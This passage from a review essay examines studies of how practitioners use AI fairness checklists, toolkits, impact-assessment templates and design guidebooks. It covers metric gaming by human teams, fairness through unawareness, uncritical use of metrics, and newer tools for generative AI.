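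Participants thought that none of this would last without support from senior managers. One called it "magic" when a chief technology officer told staff that they needed to think about ethics, because the instruction had finally come from someone with authority. The participant could write and publicise a list of questions, but couldn't enforce it on an organisation of a thousand people. Another, who had helped to adapt software for foreign languages, recalled that the company's code broke every day until programmers learned to allow for translation from the start. That change took years even though everyone could see when the software broke, whereas a fairness problem can go unnoticed inside the company.

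A checklist may also discourage people from raising concerns it leaves out. In *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues raise this objection to checklists and similar tools, citing research on environmental standards that allowed employees to voice some criticisms but implicitly ruled out others. They asked three company teams and a group of activists to play a game about what could go wrong with AI, and interviewed most of the players about how they usually discussed ethics. One company researcher said that her employer's internal tools consisted of directed questions, for instance about the use of protected demographic information, and focused less on wider effects on society. Another participant recalled a colleague raising the climate impact of language models without success.

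Item 1.1 partly answers this objection, because a team that goes through it properly has to consider whether to build the system at all. But a fairness checklist gives little support to someone worried about energy use. The choice of pause points may also disadvantage the people the list should help, because meetings to approve a product or its launch are likely to include managers. One of Widder and colleagues' participants said she would not bring up worker exploitation with managers in the room. That isn't true of every workplace, since a team that played the game with its manager reported little or no self-censorship. But in some teams, junior staff may need to go through the items among themselves before the official meeting.

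### Wanting metrics and fearing them

Madaio and colleagues also recorded several fears about checklists. A machine learning practitioner thought that "highly procedural processes" would give people a procedural idea of fairness. Another recalled people ticking off security checklists and wrongly believing their software was secure. There was also concern that engineers would look for a technical fix, because people who have spent their lives solving problems with computers get upset when they hear that computers cannot solve this one.

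The fear of gaming is harder to deal with because it conflicts with many participants' wish to include fairness among their companies' performance indicators. Companies judge teams and their managers by numbers such as revenue or user growth, and these participants said that fairness would never get time and money unless it was treated the same way. One product manager complained that fairness work did not move the "top-line metrics", which made it hard to prove that it was helping users. Yet the same manager warned that if an item required a team to meet a certain number, it would become "easy to game, without making things more fair".

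Both statements are reasonable, because people can see a number and earn rewards for improving it, which gives them reasons both to work on it and to manipulate it. Another manager argued that at an engineering company, once a process exists, "people will optimize for it and good things will happen". The pessimists agreed that people would optimise for the process but doubted that the results would be good.

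If the hospital in the example rewarded the team for closing the gap between the system's detection rates, 80% in group A and 60% in group B, the team could raise the cut-off for group A until that group's rate also fell to 60%. The team would then report equal rates, but the system would miss 60 more patients in group A and find no more in group B. Rewarding the team for completed checklists would avoid this problem but encourage the team to fill in the answers after making the decision.

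How much people game fairness measures depends partly on what happens to those with bad results. One participant imagined a vice-president receiving a quarterly list that rated each product manager green, yellow or red for fairness. The vice-president would ask managers with a red mark why they had it and how to help. Managers have little reason to hide a red mark if it brings them more staff, but they have good reason to hide one if it loses them a promotion. A machine learning practitioner feared the second outcome because existing incentives already encouraged product managers to appear to have done the right thing.

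As a compromise, item 2.3 of the checklist sets no universal threshold but requires the team to state how it will assess fairness and how large a deviation it will accept. The team does this at the Define stage, before it has any results, so colleagues can see if it later changes these criteria. The team could still choose lenient criteria at the start, so someone outside the team would have to review them.

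Evidence from American lending suggests that leaving out thresholds does not prevent gaming. US law has prohibited discrimination in lending for about half a century, and government examiners inspect lenders' efforts to comply. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people who worked in or around this system. Regulators had not told lenders exactly how much disparity was acceptable, or how much accuracy to sacrifice to reduce it. Some lenders used this freedom to experiment, and a few reported comparing thousands of candidate models to find a fairer one. Another lender often did not test ordinary models at all, because it believed that the rules were unclear and that it could justify these models as standard practice.

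An engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of searching for a fairer model that they could show the regulator. Some modelling teams also rejected any fairer model that predicted repayment less accurately than the existing one. If the existing model scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separated people who would repay from people who would not, they would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49. Several participants wanted the regulator to end these disputes by setting a numerical threshold.

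Lenders have to satisfy an outside examiner, while a technology company could adopt or ignore Madaio and colleagues' fairness checklist. Still, the lending interviews give reason not to rely on wording alone, because the same open-ended duty led to both serious searches and defensive paperwork. Participants said that examinations did more than the risk of private lawsuits to get the work done. A voluntary list with no thresholds and no examiner depends much more on the goodwill of the people using it.

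### The hardest items

When Madaio and colleagues asked which items would be difficult, participants singled out consulting the people a system might harm and monitoring fairness after launch.

Many participants agreed that consulting affected communities was important, but most thought they lacked the resources or the methods. Companies know how to test a product with its users, but the people at risk are often not the users. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a researcher working on crime-prediction software. The researcher might ask the police, who will use it, and never speak to residents of the neighbourhoods where the police will act on its predictions. Some participants' teams had consulted affected communities but were unsure what to do with the answers, because paying customers usually had more influence over the product.

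Monitoring was difficult for a different reason. After launch, teams already tracked a product's speed, revenue and number of users, but typically not its fairness, even if they had tested for unfairness beforehand. Such a team might take a year to notice that its app had become less accurate for older people. Consultants had even less opportunity to check, because they handed the finished system to a client.

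To compare groups of users, a team also needs to know who belongs to each group. According to Black and colleagues, many lenders estimate a borrower's race from surname and address because they seldom have this data outside mortgage lending. They still lack comparable methods for most other characteristics, including disability. A company that puts monitoring on its checklist may therefore have to collect sensitive data or guess which groups its users belong to.

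Madaio and colleagues kept these items, even though dropping them would have made the list easier to complete, and included consultation in each of the first four stages. They wanted to help teams push their organisations to change. In Launch and Evolve, the team handles incoming comments and complaints instead of seeking opinions. The researchers acknowledged that both consultation and monitoring needed better methods, which they left to future research.

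This was a defensible choice, because an employee who wants money to consult tenants or patients is in a stronger position if the official process includes consultation. A list of only what teams could already do would confirm current practice. But a team that leaves the same items blank on project after project will learn that blanks have no consequences, and may start leaving other items blank too. Consultation also takes time from the people consulted. The item on datasets includes a warning against overburdening small groups with requests for data, and four rounds of questions about every new product could burden them just as much.

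A company could keep the difficult items and have teams report when they haven't completed them. For example, a team could write "not done, no budget" and send that answer to whoever controls the budget. Workshops about a hypothetical checklist cannot show whether managers would respond.

### Beliefs about a checklist, not effects of one

The study records what practitioners believed a checklist could do. In the workshops, participants commented on the list, marked its items and imagined how their companies might use it. The researchers did not observe them using it on a project or compare their decisions with those of teams that worked without it. The study therefore cannot show that using the checklist changed a design, or even that it led a team to reason more explicitly about values.

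Some of the findings need no such test. Practitioners are well placed to say that their team has no fairness process, that speaking up has harmed them, or that an item makes no sense in their job. Their predictions about how a checklist would help deserve less confidence. As volunteers, they probably cared more about fairness than their colleagues did, and they gave their opinions of the list to the researchers who were designing it. A practitioner may also sincerely believe that a checklist would help them stop a bad launch, but still say nothing when the launch is a few days away.

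Madaio and colleagues called their work a first step and said they planned pilot studies with teams. They intended the pilots to gather more feedback on the checklist and on ways of introducing it, which would have revealed more about its usability than its effectiveness.

No such pilot seems to have been published. According to the project page for Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, the "first studies" produced the list and some insights into how companies handle fairness. The page mentions no trial in which teams used the checklist. The closest thing to a trial is the 13 interviews in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), three of them with people who had already used the checklist at work.

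## Follow-up studies of fitting checklists to real projects

The 2020 fairness checklist came with advice that teams adapt it to their own products, but no explanation of how to do so or whose job it was. In a 2024 follow-up, Madaio and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to try, so that they could study what they call articulation work, the planning, persuading and coordinating that other work depends on. They concluded that employers and colleagues undervalue this work, although a team can hardly use a general checklist without it.

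### Who had used a checklist before

In interviews of about an hour, participants described a recent project, looked at the checklist and adapted it to their own product and team while thinking aloud. They also drew storyboards of how they had fitted, or would fit, a checklist into their team's work, and commented on one another's drawings. Madaio and colleagues chose interviews because this work can take a long time and is hard to observe. They acknowledge that they learned only what people remembered and chose to tell them.

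Much of what they heard was prediction rather than experience. Three of the 13 had used the 2020 checklist: a research manager working on predictions for the public sector, a product manager on health projects with nonprofits, and a data scientist in health. A manager at a data science consultancy had used Deon. Two others had used sales and technical consulting checklists unrelated to responsible AI, and seven had used none.

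Madaio and colleagues quote only six of the 13, and the research manager is not among them. The quotes from the other two people who had used the 2020 checklist are mainly about what a team would need, not what happened on a particular project. The consultancy manager gives the fullest account of a team working with a checklist, but that checklist was Deon. The study is therefore a good source on the difficulties practitioners foresee, but it has little evidence of how the 2020 checklist worked in use.

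### The work of adapting a list

A team first has to choose and rewrite items. The consultancy manager's team took its list "off the shelf" and added concerns from its own field, such as protecting health information covered by US privacy law. It did this in a half-day meeting at the start of the project, or in a separate meeting about the checklist. Other participants described what they would like to do. The product manager asked whether a team could skip stages that weren't relevant. A policy and risk adviser, who had never used a checklist, wanted to group the items by theme, such as fairness testing or affected groups, instead of by the six stages.

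Participants mostly saw adapting the checklist as a job for a product or project manager, with data scientists helping to decide which items applied. Far fewer mentioned experts from outside the team, although the health data scientist wanted clinicians, nurses and billing staff to contribute. An adapted list can also cause problems when it is reused. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that modified a documentation template for one dataset and reused it for another that seemed similar, only to find that it lacked sections highly relevant to the new data.

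Next, the checklist has to fit into existing reviews and software. The policy adviser was inclined to slip fairness questions into the privacy review and make them look much like the existing requirements, because colleagues were tired of reviews. This might get the questions asked, but it could also lead people to treat fairness as just a part of privacy. The hospital system in the earlier example could protect every patient's records and still miss 40% of the patients in group B who need extra care.

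A cloud architect who advised client companies said clients liked templates they could attach to a method they already followed. The architect also wanted the checklist built into the software that teams use to plan, test and release products. Many companies have their own software for this, which may not accept a new kind of item, and participants said they had to improvise. A more basic problem is that such software is usually designed for tasks that a team completes once, but a team may have to reconsider fairness whenever its data or users change.

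Some items are hard to turn into tasks. The policy adviser loved the question about whom a system will give power to or take power from. But the adviser expected any colleague who received it to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?", and had no answer to suggest.

In the hospital example, doctors would lose some control over referrals. The team could ask a designer to add a way for doctors to refer patients whom the system has not flagged, and ask a data scientist to report each month how often they do so. Someone can finish these tasks by a set date. But to turn the question of power into tasks like these, the team first has to decide whether doctors should keep this control and whether patients should have some too. A team that enters "discuss power" in its planning software and closes the task after a meeting may never make those decisions.

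Even when tasks are clear, teams have limited time for them. The policy adviser wanted to know which items a team must do immediately and which could wait, and many participants did not know who had the authority to decide. Madaio and colleagues cite earlier research on how these choices can add to unfairness. If a team starts with the harms that affect the most users or the most profitable markets, small or poor groups will keep waiting for the harms that affect them to be addressed.

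The checklist also assumes that a team follows a system from conception to launch. Madaio and colleagues noted in 2024 that teams building on someone else's pretrained model join partway through. If the housing office in the earlier example bought a language model to answer its tenants' calls, its team could not say how the supplier had collected the training data. It would have to mark items about data collection as irrelevant, impossible or someone else's responsibility. The choice of label matters because an item the team cannot complete may still describe a real risk to tenants.

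### What a team learns from adapting the list

Madaio and colleagues suggest that the effort of adapting a checklist can be useful as a "sensitizing process" that helps a team agree on how much fairness work to do, notice possible harms and develop a shared language. If they are right, a company that gives its teams a finished, tailored list may save them time but deprive them of the most useful part of the process.

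Most of the supporting quotations are about awareness. The health data scientist saw the checklist as a way to make people realise that fairness is important to think about. The cloud architect said that when people really follow a checklist, it mainly raises awareness among those who plan projects, and that after a few rounds they have that awareness anyway. This is a plausible account of learning, but the architect's experience was with checklists unrelated to responsible AI.

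The consultancy manager described something closer to reasoning. If someone asks later in a project whether the model includes race or gender, the team can refer back to its opening discussion, in which it agreed that the answer depends on the model's goal. In the manager's example, the team was measuring effects on different groups and needed the data to see whether those effects were unequal. This reason is tied to a purpose, and a colleague could dispute it. The team had also made a choice that Deon's wording allows a team to avoid.

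The example still falls short of explicit reasoning about values. The manager did not mention what privacy the people in the data might lose, or whether any of them would object. A shared shorthand can also close a discussion. If a new colleague doubts the decision, the team may say only that they have already talked about it.

It is also unclear how much the checklist helped, because a team willing to spend part of a kick-off meeting on ethics might have reasoned just as carefully without one. Recordings of such meetings, with and without a checklist, would be much better evidence than one manager's recollection. Madaio and colleagues recommend watching teams adapt these resources at work over time.

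### Who owns the list, and who decides that an item is done

Nearly all the participants described uncertainty or tension about ownership. The cloud architect called the job of creating the template a "gray zone" and said it might never develop further without a clear owner. Once a manager had adapted the list, many participants did not know who should decide whether the team had completed an item properly.

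The product manager who had used the 2020 checklist wanted a trained responsible AI adviser on the team to read the finished document, point out what the team had overlooked and, if necessary, question whether the project should continue. Most participants who considered this role thought that nobody on their team, or even in their organisation, had enough expertise for it. The product manager also did not know who would make the final decision to launch, or whether that person should have seniority or knowledge of fairness.

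The consultancy manager worried about the opposite danger, that people would "just do it as busywork" if a compliance officer made every project complete the list. The manager preferred a "grassroots" approach, in which data scientists who cannot stop a project use the checklist to force a conversation with people who can. But the manager admitted that this works only when people engage in good faith, and did not know how to make a company do so.

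Someone on the hospital team has to define when a checklist item is done. The data scientist might consider the item on testing done once she has reported the 20-point gap between the two groups, while a doctor might not accept that until the team has reduced the gap. If nobody has defined "done", the person with the launch date to meet will probably choose the easier meaning. An outside approver could prevent that, but people might then write answers to satisfy the approver. The consultancy manager's approach avoids the paperwork but leaves the decision with the people who already had it.

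The cloud architect doubted that those people agree with one another. In client companies, executives worried about responsible AI, while middle managers wanted the best performance figures and many young data scientists wanted to top a leaderboard. A checklist that an executive endorses may therefore reach a team whose immediate managers reward something else.

### Whether this amounts to everyday use

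In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues take an optimistic view of the follow-up study. They write that practitioners "actively customized checklist items" and made them part of their teams' existing practices. They call this a notable shift from the 2020 finding that practitioners rarely made fairness checklists part of their daily work.

The sample is too weak to support that reading. All 13 participants customised the list because an interviewer asked them to, and only four had previously used any AI ethics or fairness checklist. Madaio and colleagues recruited through direct emails, message boards about AI fairness and referrals, which are likely to reach people who use such lists. They say they cannot claim the sample is representative. The comparison with 2020 is also awkward, because nobody could have been using this checklist while it was still being designed in the workshops.

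Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote the review and both checklist studies, so the citation is not an independent judgement either. The 2024 interviews show only that a few people had used this checklist, with very little about what it did for them. Checklists may well have become more common, and the review cites other studies to argue that companies are adopting responsible AI tools in general.

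### A template for impact assessments

Other researchers have since designed tools with practitioners. Among 161 studies, Deng and colleagues counted 19 that proposed tools for a particular application, field or stage of development. Many of the 19 involved practitioners in the design, including the one behind Farsight, a tool that helps people building on language models spot possible harms.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, co-designed a template for a more formal document, the impact assessment, which sets out what a system is for, whom it may help or harm, and what the organisation will do about the risks. The European Union's AI Act requires one for certain high-risk uses. The researchers worked with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts in individual half-hour sessions, and revised the template after each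 batch of sessions.

The researchers revised the template to address difficulties practitioners had with it. Early participants could not tell from it who would use a system, so the researchers divided the description of the system's use into five parts: purpose, technical capability, field, user and the people affected. A compliance expert reported that teams found it "too complicated and too remote" to list risks separately for organisations, individuals and groups, so the researchers instead sorted risks by whether they came from the technology, from people's interaction with it or from its wider effects on society. They also wrote 32 statements, based partly on the 2020 fairness checklist, to guide teams through the form so that they would not have to start from a blank page.

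To test the result, Bogucka and colleagues chose an app meant to improve company meetings by monitoring employees' behaviour in them. Two people who had worked on the app responded to the 32 statements, and the researchers turned their responses into a report. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then used 12 statements to rate this report and a simpler one with much the same content. They found the new report more complete and broader in its coverage of impacts, and found both reports easy to use. They rated the new report's alignment with the AI Act lower than its alignment with the other two sets of rules and standards behind the template.

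These ratings measure what readers thought of a finished document. One engineer said that its references to the AI Act convinced her that the meeting app was high-risk, which suggests that a report can raise awareness. But Bogucka and colleagues do not report whether the two people who supplied the answers changed the app or thought differently about monitoring colleagues. Some participants imagined using the template during design, and six wanted software to help fill it in, though this would save time on a step where a team might have to think.

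Bogucka and colleagues describe the eight practitioners who rated the template as new participants, but their ages, qualifications, fields and years of experience almost exactly match those of the first eight co-designers. This may be an error in the published table. If the two groups were the same people, the raters were judging a template they had helped to make.

### Later tests with practitioners

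The same research group then tried to make impact assessments easier to read. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) developed a short card with 12 people in focus groups and tested it online with 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. The test used two systems, a biometric supermarket checkout and a car number plate detector. Participants read a card about one system and a full report about the other, and after each they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card than with the full report.

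An email that gives reasons for or against a system is closer to explicit reasoning than a rating of a template is. But the card supplied the risks, benefits and proposed remedies, so Bogucka and colleagues tested how well people can use an assessment someone else has written. The result may not apply to the team that has to write it.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, tested whether a checklist helps practitioners find the risks themselves. In their web tool, a developer describes a planned system in blocks, one for each stage of the work. Product managers and designers then examine the blocks using checklist questions, such as whether the problem is ethical to address. A fuller version adds imaginary people the system might affect, and a language model simulates their concerns. Eight practitioners had commented on early designs in interviews, a lighter form of co-design than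 the 2020 workshops.

For the test, Wu and colleagues formed six teams of three practitioners who did not know one another. In each team, a developer drafted plans for three systems based on real AI incidents. A product manager and a designer separately looked for harmful design choices, spending about 15 minutes on each plan. They found an average of 1.9 problems each with an ordinary online document and a table for listing harms, 3.7 with the blocks and checklist, and 5.6 with the imaginary people added. Two of the researchers, who did not know which tool each answer came from, rated the harms found with AI LEGO as more likely to occur but no more severe.

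This is good evidence that the tool helps people notice problems while they are using it, especially as participants needed no experience of responsible AI. It is harder to say how much the checklist contributed, because the blocks also changed how developers wrote their plans, and five of the 12 reviewers complained of unclear jargon in the ordinary documents. The rise from 1.9 to 3.7 therefore reflects both better questions and clearer plans.

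A count of problems also does not measure how carefully anyone weighed them. One designer worried that, without further research, there was no way to know whether the simulated concerns were true or which mattered most. Some reviewers thought the imaginary people would give them stronger arguments for challenging a developer, but they did not have to make those arguments, because they worked alone and the developers did not revise their plans afterwards. Nobody had to decide during the sessions which problems were worth changing the design for.

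## Observed sessions with fairness toolkits and guidebooks

The AI LEGO test recorded practitioners noticing problems but not acting on them. Only a few other researchers have given practitioners a tool and a model to build or judge, and watched what they did. In their 2026 review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues counted 106 that used interviews and three that used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do a task and asks them about it. The most detailed accounts of such sessions date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly concern models that make predictions from tables of data, so their findings may not apply to work on chatbots and other generative AI.

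### Deleting the column for sex

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Participants first spent 30 to 60 minutes working on a model to help teachers decide which pupils needed tutoring, using records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. Then, in an hour-long session, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and wrote code with whichever they preferred, while thinking aloud.

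Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness". None of the seven considered whether other columns might stand in for the sensitive attributes.

Deleting a sensitive column fails because the remaining columns can carry the same information. In an invented example, a school has 100 girls and 100 boys, and 40 of each need tutoring. Teachers referred 30 of the 40 boys but only 20 of the 40 girls, perhaps because the girls were quieter about struggling. A team trains a model on those referrals and deletes the column for sex. The only column left records whether a student takes dance, and 80 of the girls and 20 of the boys do.

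Dancing is unrelated to needing help, but teachers had referred 28 of the 100 pupils who don't dance and only 22 of the 100 who do, so the model scores non-dancers higher. If the school fills 100 tutoring places by score, 80 go to boys and 20 to girls. The tutors then reach 32 of the 40 boys who need them, but only 8 of the 40 girls.

Keeping sex as an input would not have solved the problem either, because the bias comes from the old referrals. A model given each pupil's sex would have learned that teachers refer boys more often, and would have assigned all 100 places to boys. The simplest way to discover the bias is to compare the results for girls and boys, which requires the column the team deleted. The team can keep that column for checking and still leave sex out of the model. Some remedies also require the attribute. The hospital team in the earlier example could not lower the cut-off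 score for group B without knowing which patients belonged to it.

No participant got this idea from the toolkits. It came up mainly while participants were preparing their data, when the toolkits offered little help.

### Changing the problem to suit the toolkit

The toolkits influenced which type of model participants built. Seven participants had built models that predicted a quantity. Both toolkits gave more support to models that sort people into categories, and five of the seven switched to that type. One said the change made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkit determine what kind of problem they were solving.

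Whether a model predicts a grade or a category affects who gets help. If it predicts grades out of 20, a school can start with the pupils who are furthest behind. If it instead sorts pupils into "needs tutoring" and "does not", someone has to choose a pass mark. With a pass mark of 10, a pupil predicted to get 9 is treated the same as one predicted to get 2, and a pupil predicted to get 10 gets no tutoring. That may be a good policy, but a participant who adopts it because the example code was written that way hasn't considered whether it is.

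Most participants also copied code from the toolkits' examples. The example code already specifies a fairness metric and a sensitive attribute, so anyone who copies it also adopts someone else's judgement about what matters. Only one participant tried to reason through what those choices might imply. Several of the others said that at work they would consult experts on education or the law, but they had nobody to ask during the session, so they were not simply careless.

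The time limit may explain some of the haste, but participants said they would do the same at work, where one said "there is always a time constraint". Deng and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. The survey is weak evidence, because only 21 people finished it and they were probably unusually interested in the subject.

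### Running every metric

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, compared practitioners' work with and without a toolkit. In 2022 they asked 30 practitioners to talk through how they would help a hospital predict which patients it would readmit within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. After the first task, these ten took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then did a similar task about predicting people's use of medical services.

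The tutorial visibly changed how the ten newcomers approached fairness, which they had not readily considered before. Afterwards they discussed whether the model's results might be unfair, compared fairness metrics with one another and with accuracy, and began to plan remedies, though some of this was superficial. Balayn and colleagues saw no change in how practitioners thought about harms the metrics don't measure, such as the working conditions of data labelers and the model's energy use, or about whether the system should be built at all.

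It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the toolkit, because the interviewers also asked about harms. One participant said that this conversation had changed their view more than the toolkit had. A third group that had the conversation but no tutorial would have helped to separate the two effects.

Twelve of the 30 practitioners ran all the metrics the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the task. They declared the model satisfactory once certain metrics reached certain values, which they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the 10 newcomers did this, compared with 4 of the 9 people with some experience of fairness work and 2 of the 11 most experienced.

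Fairness metrics can disagree for good reason, even when a practitioner runs all of them. The bank's fraud model in the earlier example would pass a test of equal error rates but fail a test of whether its flags are equally reliable at any age. Someone who ran both tests would still have to choose between them.

Running every metric also makes it easy to choose a justification afterwards. AI Fairness 360 had more than 70 metrics in 2022, and a manager who wants to launch can probably find one that gives a favorable result. Balayn and colleagues do not report anyone doing this deliberately. But if a practitioner hasn't said in advance which metric matters and what value is good enough, colleagues can't tell whether the metric was chosen carefully or because it gave a good result. This is another reason to set the criteria early, as the 2020 fairness checklist requires.

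### Explaining away a suspicious chart

A chart can have a similar effect. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied interpretability tools, which show how much each piece of information contributes to a model's predictions. People looking for bias in a model may well start with these tools, although they are not ethics toolkits.

The researchers asked six data scientists what commonly went wrong in their work, then built those problems into a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The chart for age then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the model with one of two tools, InterpretML or SHAP, and answered questions about it.

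Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion about the jump. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran extra tests on age, found that the results agreed with the tool, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. That average overstates what they noticed unprompted, because the researchers asked fairly direct questions about two of the six, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. The other four were faults planted in the data, and participants spotted them 11 times out of a possible 44, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

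Kaur and colleagues followed this with an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned about half to see the real charts and the rest to see scrambled ones, in which the least important information appeared as the most important. People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they had noticed something, but they rated it as no less ready for use. Across all groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness.

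Awareness therefore did not lead to a different decision in the survey. The ratings were not binding, and some of these people might have been more careful with a real product, or less careful with a manager waiting.

The charts led one participant to dismiss a concern about bias and another to raise an ethical question. The first looked at the most important factors and concluded that ethnicity and gender bias had little influence on the model. This is the same mistake as deleting the column for sex, since other factors can stand in for the sensitive one. The second saw that marital status was the strongest predictor of income and asked whether a lender should then approve loans to married people and refuse single ones. Both were looking at charts from the same tool, so the charts alone cannot explain the difference. More experienced participants tended to give lower readiness ratings, although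 the researchers had not planned to test this correlation. The problem seems to have lasted beyond 2020, as Kaur (2024) points to several studies in which both practitioners and ordinary users misused or over-trusted such tools.

### A guidebook that gives no score

Google's People + AI Guidebook contains advice, examples and worksheets for designing products that use AI. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 users of the guidebook, mostly designers and product managers, from 23 teams. The study relied on recollections rather than observed sessions, but the researchers asked each person to walk through a recent case and, where possible, share the worksheets and other materials they had made.

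In the clearest example of a change in reasoning, a designer working on medical diagnosis had team members separately fill in a worksheet on who the product was for, what it was for and what its users would gain. Their answers differed, so the team had to discuss them. If they had filled it in together, they might have accepted the first confident answer.

Participants also said the guidebook helped them look for risks. They went through the steps a user would take with their product and marked the points where errors might occur or users might lose trust. Most recalled using its advice to influence the product. One design manager's team, for instance, added explanations and gave users more control. This is closer to evidence of changed decisions than anything from the toolkit sessions, though it relies on participants' recollections, which may be selective.

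There is less evidence that the guidebook helped teams identify harms. Yildirim and colleagues do not describe a specific harm that a team discovered because of the guidebook, and most participants became aware of problems only during testing or after launch. One said that the guidebook had got them "from nowhere to somewhere", but that they had to see how features affected real users before they could put its principles into practice. Few used the chapter on collecting data, because most worked with models that others had already trained. Some also had little chance to ask whether a project needed machine learning, as with one designer whose projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning".

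All the participants had chosen to use the guidebook, and 16 of the 31 worked at Google, which also funded the study. For these reasons, their complaints about the guidebook are stronger evidence than their praise.

### How a number can end a discussion

Together, these studies suggest how a tool might make a team reason less. Every fairness metric reflects a judgement about which harm matters. Equal error rates protect honest customers from being flagged more often because of their age, while equal reliability protects those whom the bank has flagged. When a toolkit supplies the metric, the practitioner gets a result without making that judgement. The team can then discuss whether 0.08 is low enough, which feels like a discussion of fairness, without considering who might be hurt. Yes-or-no checklist items can hide a choice similarly, but a number looks more like a finding and is harder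 for a colleague without technical training to challenge.

None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and it fits some participants better than others. The ten newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study hardly discussed fairness before they had a toolkit, so a number could not have cut that discussion short. The risk is greater in a team where a data scientist presents a reassuring figure just as a designer or doctor is about to raise an awkward question. Researchers could test this by asking some teams to write down the most serious harm before they run a toolkit and others to do so afterwards, then comparing the harms they name and the changes they make.

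A product manager told Yildirim and colleagues that a recommendation was more persuasive coming from Google's guidebook than as one person's opinion. This helps a designer whom engineers would otherwise ignore, but it could equally help someone end a discussion by citing Google instead of giving a reason.

Discussing fairness with others seems to help practitioners choose metrics according to the case. In Balayn and colleagues' study, seven participants had learned about fairness partly from researchers and three from working in interdisciplinary teams, and all ten chose metrics this way. They may have been more thoughtful to begin with, and ten people is a small group, but the pattern is consistent with the example of the worksheet that started an argument.

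### Making it cheaper to start

There is still a good case for quick, simple tools. Many practitioners do nothing about fairness, and a crude check may be the first their model has had. A newcomer in Balayn and colleagues' study could imagine running a quick check, finding something unexpected and deciding to explore it. Another said seeing the toolkit work had made them realise bias was not only in the dataset. A third participant thought the variety of options was useful because it showed people that no fixed series of steps would produce a fair model.

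Some people also use toolkits to learn about fairness. In the 2022 survey by Deng and colleagues, 32 of the 39 people who answered the question said they would explore a toolkit to learn fairness concepts and vocabulary. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness, which left many with few other places to learn about it. Several participants in the think-aloud sessions liked Fairlearn's visual dashboard because it would help them explain a problem to managers who do not read code.

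The experienced practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study were much less likely to accept the metrics uncritically, which is encouraging as toolkits become more common in companies. But the researchers compared different people at one time instead of following the same people over years. Using toolkits may have made practitioners more critical, or uncritical people may have lost interest in fairness and never become experienced.

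The sessions lasted only an hour or two, and participants were often using the toolkit for the first time, alone and on unfamiliar data. Some of their mistakes may disappear after a few projects. Someone who has worked in a school for ten years might also see at once that dance is a proxy for a student's sex. But participants knew that researchers were listening, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone. The sessions are good evidence that these mistakes are easy to make even with the tool open on the screen, but they provide little evidence of how often such mistakes reach a finished product or how often a colleague catches them first.

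### Generative AI

Practitioners working with generative AI often have to decide what to measure before any toolkit is useful. In mid-2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who tested systems built on language models for harms such as stereotyping or demeaning a social group (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025). The researchers did not watch anyone work.

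These 12 people were far less trusting than the newcomers to fairness toolkits. Each had rejected at least one publicly available test because it did not suit their system or because they doubted that it measured what it was supposed to. One examined a dataset meant for detecting gender bias and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another worry was that the test questions might have been in a model's training data, in which case a good score would mean very little.

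One participant said the difficulty with metrics is that "you end up with a number", and then someone has to decide when that number becomes a problem, so the metric raised a question about values. But the participants were specialists whose job was to evaluate such systems, and Harvey and colleagues think their sample leans towards people who had run into trouble with the tests. They emailed 73 potential participants they did not know and interviewed only one of them.

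A discussion can also end before anyone measures the harm. Several participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. This is sensible when time is limited, but even a serious harm can then go unmeasured because it is hard to fix. If a team never tests whether its chatbot demeans speakers of a minority dialect, the person who could fund a fix will have no test results showing the problem.

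There are still few published studies in which researchers watch practitioners do this work. AI LEGO is one, but it tested planning rather than a finished system. For *WeAudit* (2025), researchers watched ordinary users think aloud as they wrote prompts and looked for harmful results. The practitioners they interviewed all used crowdsourcing platforms to recruit people outside their teams for such testing. This can uncover harms a team wouldn't think of, but the practitioners then receive a list of failures instead of finding them, and still have to decide which ones matter.

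Newer tools automate even more of the work. In the 2026 study *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, participants look for failures in an AI shopping agent, both unaided and with an AI assistant that invents difficult requests, flags possible failures and drafts the report. They then compare the two versions, including which one helped them think more critically. That is the right question, but people who have just received a well-written report may overestimate how much of the thinking was theirs. A stricter test would ask them to defend the report's most serious finding, without the report, to a colleague who wants to launch the agent.

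## Field studies of company commitments and design decisions

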